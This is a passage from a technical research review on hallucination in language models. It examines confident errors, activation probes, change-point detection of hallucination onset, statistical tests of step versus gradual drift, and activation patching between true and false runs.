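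Simhi and colleagues found that the same questions kept producing confident errors under different prompts. On one of the two question sets, the overlap between the confident errors under different prompts averaged 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random samples of errors of the same size. This overlap makes noise an unlikely explanation, although a few confident errors would be expected because any threshold on an imperfect measure leaves some errors on the wrong side.

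Chat training seems to make models more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9B version.

Models can also be confident about questions that have no answer. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts responses by whether the model gives the same answer each time and whether its token probabilities are high. (One of the four categories is called "Drift", but it refers to confident answers that differ between samples, not to change within an answer.) On 500 unanswerable questions, 62% of Llama 3 8B's responses, 72% of GPT-4o's and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell into the confident and consistent category. Detectors based on token probabilities, agreement between samples and the judgement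 of other models all did little better than guessing.

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini can't separate consistent responses from inconsistent ones, because the agreement measure Chauhan used for them gave every response a score of zero, which put them all on the same side of the threshold. The figures do show that most of the responses had high token probabilities. For questions about obscure people and things, however, the largest group of responses in all three models had low confidence and varying answers. Falling confidence is therefore a sign of some missing facts, but a model can also give an answer that looks certain when it lacks the fact.

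Both studies used short answers, so they can't show how common confident errors are in a long biography. The spike at the onset doesn't rule out such errors, because the average rise of 0.82 nats in Qwen3-8B could come from a moderate rise in every answer, or from a rise of about 2 nats in 40% of the answers and none in the rest.

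## What activations show during generation

Token entropy depends only on the model's prediction for the next token. The hidden state holds far more information, so it could move towards a region associated with hallucination while the output still looked confident. Researchers have found many signals in activations that differ between true and false text. Far fewer studies track such a signal over the course of an answer, and in those that do, the signal can rise for reasons unrelated to truth.

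### Scoring every token

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 probe, SAPLMA, reads the hidden state at the last token of a text and gives the whole text one score. A probe has to score each token to track an answer as the model writes it.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe of this kind. They asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check each of these entities on the web. Entities without enough evidence counted as hallucinated. The probe's score for token i is

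p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way up the model, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until tokens in false entities score high and other tokens score low. An entity takes the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may lie in just one of them. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

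These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The probe with adapters catches about 70% of the false entities in long answers, at a threshold that also flags 10% of the supported ones. Some of the remaining errors may be in Claude's labels. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the entities they hadn't changed.

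So activations contain information about false entities that the model's confidence does not. This is good evidence for the drift hypothesis's third claim, that activations show hallucination, but it is little help in judging whether the change is gradual. For much of the training, any token outside an entity has the label "not hallucinated", even an "and" between two invented names. A probe trained this way learns to lower its score towards zero between entities, which could hide any slow drift.

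The probes also work on text that the model didn't write. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe over another model's answers, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The model reading the answers was only processing finished text, so it had not drifted into the false name. The probe must therefore respond to something that is also present in a model's hidden state when it reads, perhaps whether the name is familiar in that context. A shortage of facts would easily explain both this and any rise in the scores late in a biography.

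### Step scores and running scores

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for gradual change. They treat hallucination in long reasoning as a hidden state that evolves, not a single bad event. Their data are about 8,200 usable chains of reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The chains average 18 to 32 steps, with each sentence counted as a step.

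Claude 4.5 labeled each step for whether it introduced something wrong or unsupported, and separately for whether the reasoning so far had entered a hallucinated state. In the Llama chains, it labeled 39% of steps as wrong or unsupported in themselves, but it labeled the reasoning so far as hallucinated at 59% of steps.

The single-step probe looks for new errors using an average of the hidden states in the current sentence, weighted somewhat towards later tokens. Its AUROC was 0.88 for Llama, 0.87 for Qwen and 0.93 for DeepSeek. A SAPLMA probe trained on the same labels got 0.83, 0.82 and 0.91. Averaging the hidden states over the whole chain so far did slightly worse than SAPLMA, probably because each new sentence changes a longer average less.

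A separate probe produces the running score from the same input plus the step score. Its AUROC over all steps was 0.87 to 0.88. In the example chains that Lu and colleagues plot, the running score rises quickly after a wrong step and falls only after several correct ones, which looks like a model staying in a hallucinatory region.

Much of the pattern could come from how they built the score. The label it learns from is a verdict on everything so far, so it tends to stay the same from one step to the next. They also filtered out chains whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical, apparently including some sudden recoveries. One part of the training then compares the two scores:

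Δ_t = max(0, step score − running score)

The penalty is Δ_t² multiplied by the square of the step score. It pushes the running score up when that score is below the step score, but never pushes it down when it is above. Lu and colleagues describe step-level judgements, which lack these features, as prone to abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the model's own state changes smoothly.

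The step scores also depend on position. For Llama, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a chain to 0.82 in the last third, but the share of wrong steps that the probe caught at a fixed threshold rose from about a third to over 80%. Since the probe caught more errors despite ranking steps less well, it must have given later steps higher scores in general. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged a few per cent of the correct steps in the first third of a chain and about a third of the correct steps in the last.

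Drift could produce this result if earlier errors had affected the model's internal state even during sound steps. But the probe may have just learned that late steps are usually wrong, since by the same calculation roughly a tenth of the steps were wrong in the first third and more than half in the last. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare late sound steps from chains with errors and chains without.

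At the end of a chain, the running score also predicts whether the final answer is wrong, with an AUROC of 0.92 for DeepSeek but only 0.73 for Llama. The method classified 78% of Llama's chains correctly, which is not much better than the roughly 73% it would have gotten by labeling every chain wrong.

### Change across layers

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, also measure movement, but across the model's layers. For each token, they compute how similar the hidden state at every layer is to the one at the last layer, then find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. They count a token as confident if the similarity varies little before the bend and climbs steeply after it.

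The method was tested on Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 items from each of six datasets. On school maths problems with Llama 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.65 for the other strong baseline. The gain was much smaller on conversational questions with Qwen 7B, where the method scored 0.767 and the best baseline scored 0.760. The method needs only one pass through the model.

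Bu and colleagues score a whole answer with a weighted sum of its token scores, which removes the order of the tokens. A model that settled slowly on every uncertain token could therefore get the same score as one that settled more slowly as the answer went on. The individual token scores could be plotted along a long answer to look for drift.

### Sixteen versions of a prompt

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and added text one snippet at a time over 15 rounds. Counting the bare question, which served as the baseline, this made 16 versions. In one series the snippets were relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. In the other they were irrelevant or misleading.

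The experiment covered six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each round, Wei and colleagues measured how far the last token's hidden state in the final layer had moved from its baseline:

D = 1 − cos(h_t, h_0)

This measure is zero if the two vectors point the same way. The paper reports that hidden-state drift and hallucination rose together and levelled off after five to seven rounds, and calls this causal evidence that drift raises the risk of hallucination.

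Their figures give little support to that conclusion. In Llama 3 8B with relevant snippets, D was 0.19 after one round, 0.24 after three and 0.21 after fifteen. In Qwen2.5 1.5B with irrelevant snippets, D fell from 0.14 after the first round to 0.06 after the ninth. Hallucination rates had little room to rise, because they were already between 78% and 96% after one snippet. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests each comes from 50 questions. If so, the rise from 82% to 90% in Falcon3 7B with relevant snippets is a difference of four answers.

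The high rates may come partly from the detector, which counted an answer as hallucinated if it failed any of three checks. One check looked for names or numbers that weren't in the reference answers, so a correct answer with an extra detail would fail.

The detector also seems to have scored more than the answers. From the ninth round, the average similarity between the outputs and the reference answers was identical to four decimal places in models from different developers. Different models don't normally write answers that similar. The scored text probably included the added snippets, which were the same for every model. If so, the hallucination rate would have risen with the length of the prompt, whatever the models answered.

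Length also explains the increase in attention entropy, the internal measure that did rise steadily. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt. In Llama 3 8B with relevant snippets, it was 0.62 above its baseline after one round and 1.46 above after fifteen. A longer prompt has more tokens to attend to, and doubling the number of tokens raises the maximum possible entropy by 0.69.

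Wei and colleagues also report a threshold. They compared each round's attention pattern with the baseline using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. In every model, the divergence reached about 0.67 after one snippet and 0.69 after several. They interpret 0.69 as the point where attention "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct, but that value is the measure's maximum. The baseline prompt is short, and they padded its attention pattern with near-zero values to match the length of the longer prompt's pattern. Once most of the attention falls on the added text, the two patterns hardly overlap, and the divergence approaches ln 2 even if the answer is right.

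The drift in this experiment also occurs between separate prompts rather than within an answer. A test with harmless text of the same length could show how much of the movement is related to misleading content.

### Signals at the start of an answer

If the truth of an answer is largely settled before the model begins writing, a probe on the question should do nearly as well as one on the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two on questions that models answered from memory. They had GPT-4o mark each answer right or wrong and trained a small network on hidden states from a middle layer. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B were:

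| Question set | Question only | Question and answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| NQ-Open | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| WebQuestions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the probe achieves 85% to 90% of its full performance from the question alone. Together with Akarlar's similar result from a probe on the prompt state of a much smaller model, this is strong evidence that much of the risk exists before the first word, at least for short factual questions. It doesn't show that the model has already entered a hallucinatory state, because the probe may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A question about an obscure village, for example, is risky however the model answers it.

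Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested the probe partway through answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions where the model reasons before it chooses. AUROC rose steadily as the probe received more of the answer, but only by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the tokens and the whole text. The true rise may be even smaller, because they trained the probe on complete answers and then tested it on incomplete ones. The rise is also an average over many answers, so it doesn't show gradual change in any single one.

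The signal seems to have more than one source. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes experiments on 12 models that blocked the flow of information from a question's key words to see how a probe's predictions changed. Some predictions depended on the question, and others on information in the generated answer. This could explain why a question-only probe does well and why including the answer still improves its predictions.

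In machine translation, some hallucinations are visible in the model's attention from the first word. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) compared 324 hallucinated German-to-English translations with 2,882 correct ones. In the correct translations, the model's attention moved quickly around the source sentence for roughly the first quarter of the output, then settled. In the hallucinated ones, attention was on average already fixed on a few source words at the first step, and it moved about a third less from one step to the next.

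This early difference contrasts with a gradual decline, but it applies mainly to one kind of error. The best attention measure had an AUROC of 0.96 for translations that had nothing to do with their source, 0.67 for those partly detached from it, and 0.51 for those that repeated themselves. A model that ignores the source sentence would be expected to differ from the start. Onyshchuk and colleagues also measured attention to a source text, in a system with separate parts for reading and writing, whereas the model writing Matthew Perry's biography had no source text.

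### An audit of 22 detectors

High scores for activation-based detectors can also come from the test data. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections of answers, using 12 open-weight models. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B and tested the other 11 models with four methods on two collections.

In four of the collections (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contained a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector could then succeed by picking up differences in wording. To show how easy this was, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer and never looks inside a model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval. Some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

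| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word comparison | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Their inter-layer probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The inter-layer probe, DRIFT (unrelated to Bhatnagar's detector of the same name), averages hidden states over the whole response at each of four layers and uses the differences between those layers. HaloScope looks for unusual patterns in hidden states without using labels, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether ten sampled answers contradict each other.

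The word comparison needs the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. Its high score shows that the dataset is easy to exploit, but not that a particular probe exploited it. In a more convincing test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu let the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and their probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

This makes near-perfect results on HaluEval hard to trust. Cherukuri and Varshney report an AUROC of about 0.98 for hallucination basins on HaluEval, but the word comparison scores at least as high, so their result may reflect the wording of the answers rather than a basin. This objection does not apply to Obeso, Lu or Bhatnagar, who labelled answers that models had written freely.

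The audit's other main finding is that most established detectors scored close to chance when the answers were not in the prompt. But many of them, including HaloScope and SelfCheckGPT, also scored close to chance on HaluEval, where the answer was in the prompt, so its presence had not inflated their scores. Some of these failures may come from the audit's setup, which compressed every model to 4-bit precision and used its own version of at least one detector.

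SAPLMA and the inter-layer probe were the consistent exceptions, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models. Joining the layers worked as well as taking the differences between them, so the change from layer to layer added nothing. HaluBench isn't a perfectly clean test either, because the word comparison scores 0.77 there in the audit's results table. One of the audit's diagrams puts that score near 0.50, but the reported gap between the probe and the comparison matches the table.

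### The RAGTruth result

In their audit, Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than chance. But their results table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another method. They don't explain the discrepancy, and their conclusion is wrong if the 0.78 is correct.

There is another reason to doubt that activations carry no signal on RAGTruth. The audit correctly treats the dataset's answers as freely generated, but they came from several source models, separate from the models that later score them (*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B was therefore processing text that other models had written, as in Obeso's tests across models.

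*Grounding Probes* (2026) concludes that detecting hallucinations doesn't require the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Its probes read the hidden states of an observer model instead. They were trained on RAGTruth's training answers and tested on separate ones. The paper cautions, however, that both sets follow the same annotation rules, so a probe could learn the annotators' habits instead of whether the source supports a claim.

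The audit used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while the inter-layer probe had 49,164 inputs. The audit also averages over the whole response. A nine-token hallucination in a 150-token answer contributes 6% of that average, so a brief change could easily disappear. SAPLMA reads only the last token, and by then the answer may have returned to supported text. Near-chance results from these methods therefore don't rule out a clear signal at the hallucinated words.

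The audit also provides evidence on whether there is a single truthful region that a probe could find. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.60, although one training-test pair reached 0.73. Bhatnagar's question-only detector did much better in a similar test, usually scoring between 0.72 and 0.88. But its four datasets all consisted of factual questions, while the audit's ranged from law to document summaries. A direction that separates right from wrong trivia answers may not help detect errors in a summary.

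### Length

Even the length of an answer can predict hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. If the rate rises evenly in between, ranking answers by token count gives an AUROC of about 0.73. This makes the audit's near-chance scores on RAGTruth even more surprising, because a probe that had learned only length should have scored higher.

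*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors, partly because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. A detector that only counted tokens would produce a score that rises smoothly through every answer, true or false.

Researchers can control for length in several ways. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* matches true and false answers by length, which lowers the score of a length-only classifier to between 0.50 and 0.53. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests its activation-based detector within four length groups. The AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four, though it falls to about 0.87 for the longest tenth of the outputs.

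Gabriel and Wang checked whether their first-token score merely tracked length. On one question set, the score had a weak correlation with length (−0.13 to −0.16), which nearly vanished when they controlled for correctness. On the other, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

All these checks compare whole answers, so they can't rule out an effect of position within an answer. Ruling that out would require comparing true and false answers at the same token position, using a score computed from the current token alone. If the score rises equally in both, the cause is length or position. The true and false answers would also need to cover the same topic, because harder facts could otherwise explain a rise that appears only in the false ones.

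*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measures whether the variance of hidden states grows or shrinks over the turns of a conversation. This slope behaves differently across tasks, so even a reliable slope may not mean the same thing in each.

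## Measuring the onset and telling a step from a slope

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks tokens or answers, but not how quickly it reacts. A detector can score well by flagging the ninth and tenth tokens of a false claim after missing the first eight. Anyone who wants to stop an answer before it goes wrong needs to know that delay. Timing also helps test the drift hypothesis, because a gradual change inside the model should begin to show before the first false token and a sudden one should not.

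Statisticians worked out the theory of such delays for jobs like quality control. A stream of measurements follows one pattern until some unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards, and an observer has to notice the change soon without raising too many false alarms. This is change-point detection. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Igor Itkin applies it to RAGTruth, treating the first hallucinated token of an answer as the change. Two numbers describe a detector:

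- The false-alarm run length is the average number of supported tokens between one false alarm and the next.
- The detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm.

Making a detector more sensitive shortens both its detection delay and its run length before a false alarm. A detector that raised an alarm at every token would have no delay, so a delay means little without the corresponding run length.

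### A running sum of evidence

The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total S of the evidence for a change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

Here x_t is what the detector measures at token t, and p₁ and p₀ are the likelihoods of that measurement in hallucinated and supported text. The logarithm is positive when the token looks more like hallucinated text and negative when it looks more like supported text. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. S can't fall below zero, so later errors don't first have to cancel out a negative total built up over a long stretch of supported text.

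Suppose the threshold is 4.6, the evidence from six tokens is −0.5, 0.8, −1.2, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8, and the onset is at the fourth token. S is then 0, 0.8, 0, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.3, and the alarm goes off at the sixth token, two tokens after the onset.

Itkin models the labels as a two-state chain in which each label depends only on the one before it. At each token, the chance of entering a hallucinated span is 0.4% and the chance of staying in one is 90.7%. Letting these chances depend on the last two, three or four labels improved the fit by about 0.3% for each label added, and Itkin concludes that the simple chain is enough.

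That conclusion applies only to the labels. Every label before the first hallucinated token is "supported", so a longer history of labels couldn't help predict the onset, no matter how far the hidden states had already moved.

### The shortest possible delay

A theorem from 1971 gives the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the false-alarm run length and D is the KL divergence between the measurements in hallucinated and supported text. D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies. Itkin estimates it at 3.5 nats. For one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, the minimum is ln(100)/3.5, or 4.6/3.5, which is about 1.3 tokens.

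The best detector in the study took 11.5 tokens to detect the onset. It is a recurrent network that reads the answer forwards and adds its score for each token to a running sum. The score carried 0.78 nats per token, or 1/4.5 of the 3.5 available. The formula therefore predicts a delay of 4.6/0.78, or about 6 tokens, which is roughly half the actual figure. It treats each token's score as independent evidence, but neighbouring scores in this detector have a correlation of 0.94. The usual correction for correlation raises the prediction to 126 tokens, so neither version of the formula matches the observed delay.

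The lost information is hard to recover. Most of the 3.5 nats come from differences in how widely the measurements spread, but a running sum like this one mainly detects differences in their averages, which contribute only 0.40 nats. Itkin also tried a new measurement, how much five fresh answers contradicted each sentence. It added an estimated 0.83 nats but did not make the detector faster.

### Most onsets go unnoticed

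The delays above cover only the onsets that the detectors caught. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 supported tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with running sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

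Decision trees caught 40% of onsets, which contradicts the statement in the paper's summary that every detector caught less than a third. If a missed onset counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

Those figures are close to what a random alarm would achieve. The test answers average about 126 tokens, and the published delays imply that roughly 75 of them follow a typical onset. An alarm that went off at random, once per 100 tokens on average, would not go off before the onset in about 60% of answers. In about half of those, it would then go off before the end. It would catch around 32% of onsets, with a delay of 32 tokens, or about 61 tokens with the misses included. This is a rough calculation, since real onsets vary widely in position, but the linear detector does no better than the random alarm. The recurrent network is much faster when it catches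 an onset, but it catches no more of them.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is a generous allowance, since a typical error-free answer would set off at least one. Keeping false alarms to 1% of error-free answers would require a run length of about 10,000 tokens between false alarms. The theoretical minimum delay would only double, to 2.6 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of the run length, but real detectors would probably miss even more.

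None of this tests the hidden states. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* lists the 33 numbers the detectors use for each token: 20 text statistics (such as whether the word appears in the source), seven scores for whether the source entails the sentence, and six numbers based on log-probabilities. Two kinds would not be available while a model is still writing. The entailment scores cover the whole sentence, including words after the current one, and the token's relative position depends on the final length of the answer. Without these, a live monitor would presumably be slower to detect a hallucination. Another 12 of the 33 are running totals, moving averages or differences between neighbouring tokens, so a smooth rise in the detector's score could come from its inputs.

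The scoring also penalizes early warnings, because Itkin counts the onset as missed if the alarm goes off before it. That makes sense for a change at a known token, but under the drift hypothesis an alarm five tokens early could be a success.

### Onsets in hidden states

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports a much shorter delay, using a detector that does read hidden states. The detector measures how far a token's state turns from each layer to the next, combines this with the change since the previous token, and gives the token a risk score between 0 and 1. In the example "The capital of France is Zurich", the score peaks near "Zurich". The score passed 0.70 within an average of 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the first factual error. About 72% of the tokens the detector flagged belonged to false entities, and it flagged 68% of all tokens belonging to false entities.

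This doesn't mean that hidden states reveal errors ten times faster than Itkin's text features. Badu gives no false-alarm run length, so we can't tell how often the detector would raise false alarms in exchange for the short delay. Badu also doesn't explain how missed errors enter the average. The types of error differed too, and a wrong name has an obvious first token while an unsupported sentence in a summary may not. Badu cautions that the token results depend on how the annotators marked the entities, that using the score to stop a model would require checking for false interruptions, and that the experiments show only correlation.

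Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to label each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, the inside of one, or neither. On answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a small network reading one token's hidden states at a time had an AUROC of 0.90 for beginnings and 0.72 for insides. Snel and Oh found a similar gap using entropy. But only 2.4% of the tokens were beginnings. The network found 39% of them, and about a third of the tokens it flagged as beginnings were correct. A heavier classifier found 23%, and 54% of the tokens it flagged were correct. Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier only once.

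As with the entropy spike, some of that AUROC may come from detecting where claims start, since the comparison group was every other token, including "of" and "the". The classifiers also worked on another model's hidden states, as Obeso's probes did. Some detected the onsets in Mistral 7B's answers slightly better from SmolLM2's hidden states than from Mistral's own, though that test had only 57 onsets.

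The companion paper to Itkin's delay study got far worse results from hidden states. On RAGTruth answers, linear probes on the states of the model that wrote the answer had AUROCs of 0.54 for Llama 2 7B and 0.57 for Mistral 7B across all hallucinated tokens. A recurrent network on the same states reached about 0.63, compared with 0.77 and 0.83 for the 33 external features. Trying every layer of Llama 2 separately didn't help. Itkin's conclusion that the model doesn't represent the error seems too strong, because Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.87 from a linear probe on names and dates in long answers. Those answers came from memory and the labels covered only entities, and either difference could matter. RAGTruth looks like a poor place to start a study of timing.

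### Why labels always show a step

Because true/false labels can only jump, the good fit of the two-state model can't settle whether the language model itself changed gradually. These are two invented series of probe scores, with the onset at token 5 in both:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Run B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
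| Label in both runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score jumps in run A and climbs gradually in run B, but if the text becomes false when the score passes 0.5, both runs get the same labels. A two-state model fitted to thousands of runs like B would describe their labels well.

Labels between 0 and 1 don't solve this by themselves. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four language models each mark the errors in solutions to maths problems several times, and averaged the marks, so a training label could be 0.3 or 0.7. A label of 0.3 means that the markers disagreed about the token, not that the token was 30% of the way to being false. For testing, they cut the averaged labels at 0.5, which turns any slope into a step.

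### Fitting a step and a slope to single runs

A direct test has to use the scores themselves, one run at a time, because an average over runs can look gradual when every run jumps. The simplest version fits two shapes to each run. The step has one level before the change and another after it, while the slope is a straight line. For the invented runs, the total squared error of the best fit is:

| | Step | Straight line |
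|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Run B | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Real runs would be longer and noisier, and drift would be better modeled by a slope that stays flat at first, climbs for w tokens and then levels off than by a straight line through the whole biography. A step is the same shape with w close to zero, so the slope will always fit the data used to fit it at least as well as the step does. Researchers should therefore compare the two models on new topics. They would estimate the levels, the noise and the usual range of w from answers about some people, then calculate how probable the scores in answers about other people are under each model, averaging over all the tokens where the change could have happened.

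How many runs would this take? If the score has long flat stretches on either side of the climb, a true slope beats the best step by about

w · g² / (24σ²)

nats per run, where g is the gap between the two levels and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With noise half as large as the gap, a climb of 12 tokens is worth about 2 nats per run, so a few dozen runs would be plenty. A climb of three tokens is worth half a nat. With noise as large as the gap, even the 12-token climb is worth only half a nat. All of this assumes that the noise at one token is independent of the noise at the next, which is optimistic.

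Several choices in the design matter as much as the statistics:

- The probe should read only the current token's hidden state. Recurrent detectors and moving averages would smooth a jump into a slope.
- Its training labels should cover whole claims, since a probe trained to score zero between names will show a series of spikes.
- The fitted change should be free to fall a few tokens from the annotated onset, because annotators won't always agree on the exact token.
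- A third model with no change at all belongs in the comparison. If the prompt already settles the outcome, the score of a false answer may be high from the first word, and neither the step nor the slope would be right.

Position and wording each need a separate control. For position, researchers could fit the same curves to matched true answers, treating the same token position as the onset. For wording, they could compare runs that name the wrong college for a person with runs that name the right one at the same point. If the score jumps in both, the probe is reacting to the start of a claim about education. A climb before the onset would support drift if it appeared in the false runs but not in the matched true ones.

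### Lessons from neuroscience

Some neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex appear to fire gradually faster or slower while the monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether the firing rate really changes gradually or jumps in steps. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted a stepping model and a ramping model to single trials from 40 neurons whose average activity ramped. The stepping model was better for 31 of them.

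*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024) recorded many neurons at once and instead supported a gradual build-up of noisy evidence on single trials. Both findings can be right because, as Latimer and colleagues pointed out, a whole population can ramp if its neurons step at different moments. A linear probe adds up thousands of numbers from a hidden state, so its score could also climb smoothly if those numbers jumped at different moments. The test would then show how the score changed, but not how the individual numbers did.

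Sometimes the comparison gives no clear answer. In a study of dopamine signals in mice, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, about half of the single trials fitted a ramp best and half fitted a step. The researchers preferred the ramp, relying on other evidence.

The test can also mistake graded responses for two separate states. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) took a test designed to tell the two apart in brain recordings and applied it unchanged to 12,000 simulated language-model datasets. All were graded, but the test classified 989 as two-state. Its graded model assumed that every item had the same threshold. When thresholds differed, the responses at any given strength split into a high group and a low group, which a two-state model fitted better. At the setting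 with the widest spread of thresholds, the test misclassified 651 of 1,000 datasets. An adapted version made no such mistakes on the same data and detected 599 of 600 real two-state cases, although those cases were easy and its error margins were sometimes too narrow.

Hallucinated answers could have the same problem. One run might climb over five tokens and another over 60, and a slope model with a single width for all runs could do worse than the step model for that reason alone, so the width should be fitted separately for each run. Before using the test on real answers, researchers should also try it on simulated steps and slopes with realistic noise, and count how often it picks the wrong one.

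No published study seems to have run this comparison on hallucinated answers. Akarlar came closest, comparing a true run and a false run of the same prompt by the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. The divergence was zero before the first token and jumped right after it for 23 of 25 prompts, and none showed a gradual rise. But the divergence must be zero while the two texts are identical, and it normally becomes positive as soon as they differ by a word. Two true answers that opened with different words would diverge in much the same way, so the jump can't count as evidence against gradual drift until someone compares it with the divergence between pairs of true runs.

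## Patching activations between true and false runs

A probe can show that hidden states differ between true and false text, but not that the difference affects what the model writes next. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run a model twice, copy a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the second run continue. If a state from a false run makes a true run produce a false answer, something in that state must push the model towards that answer.

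Akarlar's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B patches activations between runs that gave true and false answers to the same prompt. It is the main causal evidence for an abrupt switch, but that evidence is weak.

### One prompt, two answers

Akarlar wrote 61 prompts and had the model complete each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Fourteen prompts asked for plain facts, 14 contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), 22 were about invented things such as the "Krasnov Effect", and the rest were sums, common misconceptions and questions that needed two steps. A program labelled each completion true, false or neither by searching it for keywords. For 27 prompts, it labelled at least two completions true and at least two false.

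One of the 27 prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model completed it correctly three times and incorrectly 17 times. In the paper's example of a correct completion, the model named Naypyidaw. In the incorrect example, it named Yangon, which was the capital until the mid-2000s, then correctly added that Yangon is the largest city in Myanmar. You wouldn't expect that correct addition if the model had fallen into a state where it makes things up.

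### The jump at the first token

Akarlar reports no gradual drift in any of the 25 prompts. In 23 of them, the next-token probabilities of the true and false runs split right after the first token. In the other two, both of which asked for a sum, they split one token later.

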